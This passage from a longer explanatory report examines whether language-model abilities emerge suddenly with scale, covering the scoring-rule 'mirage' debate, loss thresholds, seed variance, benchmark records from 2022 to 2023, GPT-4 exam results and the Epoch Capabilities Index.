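| MMLU | Models up to about $10^{22}$ FLOP | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, 3 to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Word in Context | GPT-3 and Chinchilla, 3 to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | PaLM with 540 billion parameters, $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |

(Gopher and Chinchilla are models from DeepMind. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar compute, because it trained on more text.)

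At the threshold for arithmetic, models are only beginning to improve, and the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 still got only 8.4% of three-digit additions right. LaMDA, Google's family of models, needed about $10^{23}$ FLOP before it began to improve. On MMLU, a thirtyfold gap in compute separates the models that guessed from those that did much better, so the threshold could be anywhere in between.

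The third case, Word in Context, is the most relevant to forecasting, because the failure of a large model was a poor guide to what a larger one of the same kind would do. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed because of its design, and proposed building a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. But Google kept the usual design, and scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters was enough for it to succeed at the task.

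The definition also covers techniques that help only large models. Writing out a chain of thought beat answering directly only in models trained with about $10^{23}$ FLOP or more, and FLAN's instruction tuning helped only the two largest models tested.

None of these thresholds is fixed for a given task. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B, a 2023 Meta model, used less compute than the largest GPT-3 but scored higher on MMLU because it was trained on more text, which was better filtered. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to chance. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, with more code and more languages.

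Those 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. Its organisers measured how steadily each task's score rose with model size (linearity) and how far the rise was concentrated in one jump (breakthroughness). Scores tended to rise steadily on tasks that drew on memorised knowledge. Jumps were more common in tasks with several steps and in tasks whose scoring gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), the tasks with high breakthroughness included identifying figures of speech and naming chemical elements, and the jumps disappeared when the organisers used scores that allow partial credit. On dozens of other tasks, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

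### All-or-nothing scoring

The effect of partial credit suggests that some jumps come from the scoring rule. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a theory that they could test. Suppose an answer is $n$ tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, then

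$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{\,n}$$

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct tokens but barely changes the last column, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds only one and a half and lifts the score from 0.11 to 0.60. If these were five models of increasing size, a graph of the last column would show an ability appearing suddenly, although the models had been improving all along. A short test makes the effect worse. With 100 questions, the weakest of the five would score zero about nine times out of ten, and a researcher would conclude that it couldn't do the task.

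Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, scores jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, scores improved smoothly. When they kept the exact-answer rule but added many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

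They then examined published BIG-bench results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed by hand occurred under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the answer, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the correct option has the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities were from the truth. They also deliberately created jumps in small networks that classify images. These networks improved gradually with size, but their improvement looked sudden when they had to classify several images in a row correctly to score a point.

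This establishes that a scoring rule can produce a jump where there was none. It doesn't follow that scoring rules produced all of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities. GPT-3's results on three-digit addition, which helped to start the debate, are a case where the theory explains only part of the jump. If an answer has three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score:

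| Parameters | Score (%) | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | 0.44 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 0.93 |

Accuracy per digit, in the right-hand column, rises more gently than the scores, but it increased more when the model doubled in size from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters than over the preceding fiftyfold increase in size. The calculation is rough, because many of the sums have four digits and an error in one digit makes errors in others more likely. Even so, the scoring rule does not seem to explain all of the change at around 13 billion parameters, and the four models in the 2023 tests did not include one of that size.

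### Objections to the mirage argument

Berti and colleagues list several weaknesses in the argument. They object to scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, because an answer of 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. This is their least convincing point, because a model that gets three of the four digits right has probably learned most of the procedure, which is what partial credit should measure.

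Their point about the graphs is better. The graph that shows smooth improvement under the strict rule has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. For users, an improvement from 10% to nearly 100% between one model and the next is still a large jump. They also think the BIG-bench analysis tested for jumps too strictly. The analysis divided the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical step between neighbouring sizes, and looked for values above 100. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would give only 8.5.

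Scores on some tasks, including modified arithmetic (ordinary sums with a changed rule) and translation from French, also jumped under metrics that give partial credit. The translation result is weaker evidence because it relies on BLEU, which Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix can exaggerate small improvements.

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring rule a year earlier. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still at chance. This supports the mirage argument, but they considered it an incomplete explanation because it doesn't show why the scores start to rise when they do.

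### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues looked for jumps in performance that would still appear under a different scoring rule. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve datasets about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

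On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and GSM8K in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. A threshold in the loss implies a threshold in size. If a model with $N$ parameters has the loss $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, it reaches a threshold $\eta$ when

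$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The team then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The probability that the model gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were learning to spread probability evenly across the options, but were not yet getting better at identifying the right one. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real threshold, and some of the smooth curves in the mirage paper might too.

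The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenization. It is also unclear whether the models acquired knowledge at the threshold or only learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. The format can't fully explain the threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four datasets are simply harder. Loss may also fail to predict ability when the training text changes. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but differed greatly in ability.

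### Many runs of the same model

Companies usually train one model of each size, so a graph of their results has one point per size. A second training run could turn out differently, because the parameters start at random values and the model sees the text in a random order. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this variation by training small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed that determines the starting values and the order.

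In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. Across 200 training runs at each model size, the results at many sizes fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that largely failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size. Training only one model of each size could have shown a jump, a steady rise or a zigzag, depending on luck. In a similar counting task, scores for one random seed jumped between two sizes, while scores for another rose almost in a straight line.

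Suppose a fifth of training runs succeed at one model size and four fifths succeed at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The researcher will then probably report that the ability emerged between the two sizes, even though the probability of success may have risen steadily with size.

The two groups stayed separate when the team replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Each run had either learned to handle longer sums or not, which goes against the mirage argument. But the result doesn't fully support the idea of a critical size either. There was a minimum, since models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, but some runs succeeded as soon as the models had three layers, well below the depth at which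 most runs did.

Because training a large language model 200 times is impractical, researchers instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the smaller model scored about 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. All copies of the larger model scored around 25% or more.

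Guessing gives a score of 25% on MMLU, so the groups differed mainly in whether the models gave a valid answer, which is a modest skill. The experiment shows that random variation can split real language models into two groups, but it doesn't show that chance determined whether GPT-3 learned arithmetic.

Berti and colleagues report further evidence for and against sharp transitions. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of more than 5,000 open models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. However, pooling models of different designs would blur any jump that comes at a different size in each family. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found two sharp transitions in how much the models learned from the biographies, one as the models grew and one as the biographies' share of the text grew. Below a critical share,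 a model learned almost none of the facts, even when each appeared thousands of times. Both transitions also appeared in the loss.

Strict scoring exaggerated many of the jumps reported in 2022, but others remain under continuous measures. In small models at least, where a jump appears depends partly on chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

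Some researchers think that graphs of scores can't show whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would call an ability emergent only if someone had found a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains it, just as temperature and pressure describe a gas without reference to single molecules. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that they are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and can't be derived from its neurons. In that sense, an ability that improves smoothly is emergent too, so calling an ability emergent no longer indicates whether it will surprise developers.

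### Emergence and in-context learning

The dispute so far has been about how suddenly abilities appear. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, question whether they are abilities of the model at all. They attribute the apparent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. In their view, solved examples in a prompt act as a kind of training, so only a test without them can show what a model can do by itself.

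They gave 22 tasks to 20 models from four families, with and without examples. Earlier work had listed 14 of the tasks as emergent in GPT-3. The most important results are those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, without fine-tuning and without examples in the prompt. On the 14 tasks, they were as follows:

- On seven tasks it beat chance, but the results of smaller models made this predictable.
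- On four tasks it did not beat chance.
- On three tasks it beat chance and the smaller models gave no warning. On two of these it was less than five points above chance, and the third was a test of facts about Hinduism.

Among the other eight tasks, performance improved unpredictably only on a test of grammar with nonsense words. One of the two clear cases depends on memory and the other on grammar, so the team concluded that no ability to reason had emerged.

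The result weakens the claim that GPT-3 suddenly acquired many abilities, but it is weaker evidence that examples, memory and grammar explain everything it can do. GPT-3 beat chance without examples on Social IQA, which asks about people's motives, and on a test of understanding short stories. The team judged that none of the 50 questions they inspected from either task could be answered from memory. GPT-3's improvement on these tasks was gradual, so it doesn't count as emergent, but it still needs an explanation. One of the four failures also means little, because the task was arithmetic with a modified rule, which can't be solved without examples that show the rule.

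Instruction-tuned models do many tasks without examples, which seems to contradict the theory. Lu and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into something that works like a set of examples, which they call implicit in-context learning. If tuning instead gave models a new kind of ability, they argue, the tasks that a tuned model can do from instructions alone should overlap little with the tasks that an untuned model can do from examples.

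To test this, they compared GPT-J, an untuned model given examples, with Flan-T5-large, a tuned model too small to benefit from examples. The two models' results largely overlapped. On 16 of 21 tasks, either both models did markedly better than chance or neither did.

This test is weak because other theories predict the same overlap. Two models will succeed at the same tasks if those tasks are easy, or if both models learned to do them in pretraining. A stronger test would be to look for tasks on which tuning helps but examples don't, a pattern the FLAN experiment had already shown on the first round of ANLI.

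Lu and colleagues extend their conclusions to GPT-4, which they did not test, and argue that further scaling will probably not reveal hidden dangerous abilities. Berti and colleagues doubt that findings on these older models apply to reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1. A simpler objection is that in-context learning itself improves greatly with size, so attributing an ability to it leaves open what larger models will be able to do. Users can also supply in-context examples themselves, for harmful tasks as well as harmless ones.

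### Predictions made in advance

According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code by fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from the run. The actual final loss was very close to the prediction.

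It also predicted how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve in HumanEval, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. A pass rate has the same difficulty as any all-or-nothing score, so OpenAI worked with its logarithm, which it expected to follow a power law:

$$-\,\text{mean of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = a\, C^{-k}$$

where $a$ and $k$ are positive constants. The company left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

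This was a real forecast, and a good one, but the method only works for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally. With enough attempts, researchers can detect a rise in the pass rate from 0.01% to 0.1%. If no small model ever solves a problem, there is no curve to extend. OpenAI's success therefore shows that developers can predict improvement in an existing skill, but not whether they can predict a new one.

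The same report includes a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, when the outcome suggests otherwise. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Researchers outside AI companies have to work with published scores from models that different companies trained in different ways. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen (2024) used scores from eleven model families spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and used them to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. For the average score on BIG-bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual BIG-bench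 tasks they were off by 18 points, though still much better than chance.

Averages are easier to predict partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the errors on single tasks were independent, averaging 23 of them would reduce an error of 18 points to about 4. The actual error of 6 points suggests that some errors are shared, as would happen if a whole family of models had better training data than other models with similar compute. On a single task, an error of 18 points is large, and could be the difference between a model that fails most of the time and one that is fairly useful.

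Researchers have tried to detect early signs of abilities that small models don't otherwise show. Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring success rates finely enough to detect even very rare successes. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller scale, which gives some warning of what a larger model may do without fine-tuning. Similarly, when Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt trained open models on the kind of task being tested, the apparent jumps in ability gradually disappeared.

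With these methods, a forecaster can extrapolate performance on a task only if somebody has thought of the task and written a test for it. Forecasters can't use them to predict abilities that nobody is looking for, as was the case with chain of thought in GPT-3. If Zhao and colleagues' results carry over to large models, two runs with the same design and data could end up on different sides of a threshold, so even a perfect forecast for a model near that threshold would be a probability.

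## Benchmark results from 2022 to 2023

The forecasts that OpenAI and Owen tested were about scores on public benchmarks, and such scores are also the main record of how fast capability grew in 2022 and 2023. Five benchmarks appear in most comparisons from those years:

- MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, runs from school to professional level. One physics question asks what fraction of a rolling disk's kinetic energy is rotational (a third). Guessing gives 25%. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the test's developers estimated that experts in each subject would score 89.8%.
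- MATH consists of school contest problems with free answers. One asks where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the vertical axis if it passes through (5, 10), and the answer is −10. On a small sample, a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.
- GSM8K has easier word problems, such as the one about Janet's ducks. Of their 16 eggs a day she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The developers published no human score, but they wrote the problems for a bright middle-school pupil to solve.
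- HumanEval gives the model descriptions of 164 short Python functions, and hidden tests check the code it writes. One function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. There is no standard human score.
- BIG-Bench Hard collects 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. In one, several people hold balls of different colours and swap them in pairs, and the model must work out who ends up with which. The average rater scored 67.7% and the best 94.4%.

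The table lists the best published score at each date, or one close to it:

| Test | Date | System | Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | January 2022 | Gopher | few-shot | 60.0 |
| MMLU | March 2022 | Chinchilla | few-shot | 67.5 |
| MMLU | October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | few-shot | 75.2 |
| MMLU | March 2023 | GPT-4 | few-shot | 86.4 |
| MMLU | December 2023 | GPT-4 | Microsoft's combination of prompts | 90.1 |
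| MATH | January 2022 | GPT-2 | fine-tuned | 6.9 |
| MATH | June 2022 | Minerva | chain of thought, voting | 50.3 |
| MATH | May 2023 | GPT-4 | fine-tuned, chain of thought, voting | 69.6 |
| MATH | August 2023 | GPT-4 | code, voting | 84.3 |
| GSM8K | January 2022 | GPT-3 | fine-tuned, second model to check answers | 55 |
| GSM8K | June 2022 | Minerva | chain of thought, voting | 78.5 |
| GSM8K | November 2022 | Chinchilla | fine-tuned, second model to rank answers | 87.3 |
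| GSM8K | March 2023 | GPT-4 | few-shot, chain of thought | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | August 2023 | GPT-4 | code, voting | 97.0 |
| HumanEval | January 2022 | Codex | fine-tuned, zero-shot | 37.7 |
| HumanEval | July 2022 | Codex | chooses among programs with tests it wrote | 65.8 |
| HumanEval | March 2023 | GPT-4 | zero-shot | 67.0 |
| HumanEval | mid-2023 | GPT-4 | writes tests, then revises its code | 91.0 |
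| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | Codex | few-shot, chain of thought | 73.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | May 2023 | PaLM 2 | few-shot, chain of thought | 78.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | December 2023 | GPT-4 | few-shot, chain of thought | 89.0 |

Benchmark scores depend on the prompting method almost as much as on the model. In December 2023 Google announced that its new model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4's published 86.4%. But Gemini had written out 32 chains of thought per question, while GPT-4 had answered directly after five examples. With five examples and direct answers, Gemini scored 83.7%. A few days later Microsoft reported that GPT-4 had scored 90.1% with more elaborate prompts.

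### From 7% to 84% on MATH

The largest rise in the table came from Minerva, presented in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages that contain mathematical notation, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. For the main results, Google put four of MATH's training problems in each prompt, with worked solutions, and did not fine-tune Minerva on the training set. When the team tried fine-tuning Minerva on MATH, the score did not improve.

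Minerva could also answer each problem many times and submit the most common answer. This helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model reaches the right answer in 35% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, a single attempt is usually wrong, but a vote over 64 attempts will almost always be right.

Because the team tested three sizes, with and without the mathematical text, the gains can be separated fairly well. The scores on MATH, in per cent, were these:

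| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so on this test training on mathematical text helped more than a sixtyfold increase in parameters. But the effect of size depends on whether the other factors are present. Enlarging PaLM from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added 7.3 points without the mathematical text, and 24.9 points with the text and voting. Because the factors multiply each other's effect, there is no single correct way to divide the 50.3% among them. The table may also understate the effect of size, since the largest Minerva trained on only 26 billion tokens of the new mixture and the smallest on 164 billion.

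The jump from 6.9% to 50.3% also exaggerates how fast models were improving, because few people had tried the test with a strong model. The 6.9% score came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested OpenAI's best public model at the time, it scored 19.1% without special mathematical training.

The team read a sample of solutions by the 62-billion-parameter model and estimated that 8% of those with the right answer had faulty or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest of MATH's five levels, the estimate was 30%.

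OpenAI set the next record, scoring 69.6% with voting. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) took the pretrained GPT-4, trained it further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to practice problems so that it would write one step per line.

The paper's main subject was a better way to choose among answers. People labelled about 800,000 steps in the model's solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and a second model learned from them to estimate the probability that a step is right. A whole solution's score is the product of those probabilities:

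$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{step } i \text{ is correct})$$

The team generated 1,860 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the checking model scored highest, which raised accuracy to 78.2%. In one example, which the team chose because the method worked, the problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. GPT-4 solved it in about 0.1% of attempts, so perhaps two of the 1,860 solutions were right. A vote would have missed them, but the checking model picked a correct one. The team had used 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems for training, so it could test on only the remaining 500, and the 78.2% did not count as a record under the usual rules.

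### Measured and estimated causes

Nobody outside OpenAI can run experiments to measure how much each factor contributed to the gain from Minerva to GPT-4, because GPT-4's size and training text are secret. The table below shows Steinhardt's guess from *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) beside the gains measured in experiments. All figures are percentage points on MATH.

| Change | Comparison | Gain | Basis |
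|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Minerva, 8 to 540 billion parameters | 19.5 | measured |
| Mathematical text | PaLM to Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 24.8 | measured |
| Voting over 64 answers | Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 16.7 | measured |
| Larger model | Minerva to GPT-4 | 5 | estimated |
| Better balance of size and text | Minerva to GPT-4 | 4 | estimated |
| More training text | Minerva to GPT-4 | 2 | estimated |
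| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | Minerva to GPT-4 | 8 | estimated |
| Less mathematical fine-tuning | Minerva to GPT-4 | −1 | estimated |
| Chain of thought | GPT-4 | 8.2 | measured, but set-ups may differ |
| Running code | GPT-4 with chain of thought to GPT-4 with code | 19.3 | measured, but model versions differ |
| Checking the answer with code | GPT-4 with code | 3.9 | measured |
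| Weighted voting over 16 answers | GPT-4 with code and checks | 10.8 | measured |

Steinhardt's largest item, the 8 points for fine-tuning on correct solutions, is doubtful. He based it on an experiment in which a similar technique raised another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%, but Lightman and colleagues say they fine-tuned only to teach the format. Without their fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 50.4% with a single chain of thought, compared with 33.6% for a single answer from Minerva, so most of the improvement was already in the released model. Steinhardt allows that companies may have begun to include such practice in their standard fine-tuning without reporting it, which could reconcile his estimate with these scores.

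The last four gains in the table come from *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4's code interpreter let the model write a short program, run it, read the result and try again if the result looked wrong. This raised the score on MATH to 69.7%. Accurate arithmetic explains only part of the benefit. The model scored 6.9 points higher when it could run code once per problem than when it used no code, and higher still when it could run code without a limit.

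The researchers then asked the model to check its answer. Checking in words made no useful difference (69.3%), but checking with code raised the score to 73.5%. When they took a final vote over 16 answers and gave more weight to those that had passed the check, accuracy reached 84.3%. It was still lowest in geometry (64.9%), where code helps less, and reached 94.1% in number theory.

The score of 84.3% with code belongs in the same series as the others if the series measures only whether a model gets the right answer. As a measure of mathematical reasoning, it is not comparable with the 50.3% scored without code. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that a script can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand possibilities, and that the human comparison scores came from people without calculators.

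### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same examinations

OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 34 examinations and tests, most of them written for people. *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives these results, among others, with OpenAI's estimate of the percentile among human candidates in brackets:

| Examination | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers), out of 400 | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) |
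| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT Math, out of 800 | 590 (70th) | 700 (89th) |
| GRE Verbal, out of 170 | 154 (63rd) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE Writing, out of 6 | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC, out of 5 | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP Chemistry, out of 5 | 2 (22nd–46th) | 4 (71st–88th) |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
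| AMC 10 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 30 (4th–8th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
| Codeforces programming rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

(AP examinations are American school examinations at university level.)

GPT-4 did better on 26 of the 34, equally well on seven and worse on one. Three of the seven ties were AP examinations on which both models had the top mark. The largest percentile gains were in the bar examination and the biology olympiad, while the mark in English literature did not improve. Both models scored less on the AMC 10 than the 37.5 points an empty paper earns, since the contest gives 1.5 points for each of its 25 questions left blank.

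On the multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4 did about as well on average as the version OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback. This is consistent with the view from the FLAN experiments that fine-tuning mostly gives access to abilities learned in pretraining.

The bar examination became the best-known result, mainly because of the claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10%. Eric Martínez examined this claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). A score of 298 is a pass in every state that uses the examination, and he did not dispute the multiple-choice part of it, which he reproduced. His objection was to the comparison group. The 90th percentile came from February sittings in Illinois, where many of the candidates had failed in July and were trying again. His estimates for other groups are much lower:

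| Compared with | Whole examination | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at a July sitting | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez also found problems in how the essays had been marked, so the score of 298 is less certain than the report suggests. GPT-3.5 would still have failed and GPT-4 would very probably have passed, a large change between models released to the public less than four months apart. But GPT-4 did not write as well as the best candidates, and a lawyer's job involves more writing than answering multiple-choice questions.

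### Subjects, languages, images and tools

The examinations cover a wide range of subjects, but all of them have short questions and answers that someone can mark. On a sample of 5,214 prompts from real users, human raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. The preference is clear, but users with ordinary requests would notice less difference than the examination results suggest.

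OpenAI used machine translations of MMLU to test GPT-4 in 26 languages. In 24 of them, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had in English. These included Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which have far less text available for training. Some questions must have lost their meaning in translation, which if anything makes the result more impressive. However, MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it measures whether a model can understand a language but not how well it writes in it.

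GPT-4 could also take images as input, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. It could explain, for example, why a photograph of a bulky old monitor plug in a phone's charging port is funny. Access to the diagrams helped less on exams than one might expect. It raised the GRE Quantitative score from the 62nd percentile to the 80th, but the version without images scored slightly higher on a chemistry olympiad paper.

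Tools further widened the range of tasks models could do. According to the UK government's 2023 paper, models could learn to use a new tool from written instructions, and people had connected them to web browsers, calculators and robots. One system searched the web for chemical procedures and wrote code to run laboratory equipment, and others played open-ended games such as Minecraft. Researchers built special software around the model for these demonstrations, so they show what was possible in 2023 rather than what a user could expect.

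### A common factor across tests

A model that scores higher on one of these tests usually scores higher on the others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto measured how strong this pattern is in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They applied principal component analysis, which summarises a large table with a few weighted averages, to the scores of about 100 public models on a set of standard benchmarks. The first average, in which every benchmark has a positive weight, accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second and third mostly separated mathematics and programming from knowledge and everyday reasoning.

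Within each family of models, the common factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Some families needed more compute than others to reach a given level, but models at the same level had similar abilities. Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models.

The correlation between scores on different tests implies that models trained with more compute and text usually do better on a wide range of tasks, and that a new model with a much better score on one broad test will probably be better at most others. It does not show that language models have a general ability, like the general intelligence that psychologists infer from correlated test scores in people. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both increase with age. Similarly, more compute and text improve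 a model on many kinds of task at once, even if it learns each kind separately.

The remaining 20% can matter a lot in particular cases. Training PaLM on mathematical text raised its score from 8.8% to 33.6% on MATH, but only from 56.5% to 58.8% on GSM8K. GPT-4 scored far higher than GPT-3.5 in chemistry, but both got the same poor mark in English literature.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models' scores on different benchmarks share a common factor, so it is reasonable to put models on a single scale. Such a scale is also necessary because individual benchmarks saturate. MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval no longer separate the best models, and some of the remaining errors are due to faults in the tests. A 2024 audit estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain mistakes, so a score in the low nineties may be close to the highest meaningful score. A test hard enough to separate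 the models of 2026 would give every model of 2022 a score near zero, so no single benchmark can cover the whole period.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this by linking many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. It treats the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. A computer finds the values that fit all the known scores best. If an old model and a newer one both took a moderately hard test, and the newer one also took a very hard test, the index can place the old model relative to the very hard test without anyone running it. The units are arbitrary.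 Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150.

GPT-4 set a record of about 126 on this scale in March 2023 and held it for about a year. The leading score hardly moved during that year, but other developers progressed rapidly, and by the end of it several companies had models at about GPT-4's level.

The benchmark table fits this timing. After March 2023, most of its new records came from using GPT-4 with code, voting or better prompts. The index mostly misses these gains because it relies on fairly standard ways of testing.

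The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks, including contamination. It also depends on one number describing a model well enough, and the literature and chemistry marks show that this is only roughly true.

### Difficulty and length of tasks

At first, language models improved quickly at arithmetic with longer numbers. In 2020, GPT-3 got only 9.3% of five-digit additions right. In 2022, Minerva got more than 80% of ten-digit additions and more than 20% of 18-digit additions right without a calculator.

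On harder kinds of problem the gains were smaller. LeetCode, a website for practising programming, grades its problems by difficulty:

| LeetCode problems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Hard | 0 of 45 (0%) | 3 of 45 (7%) |

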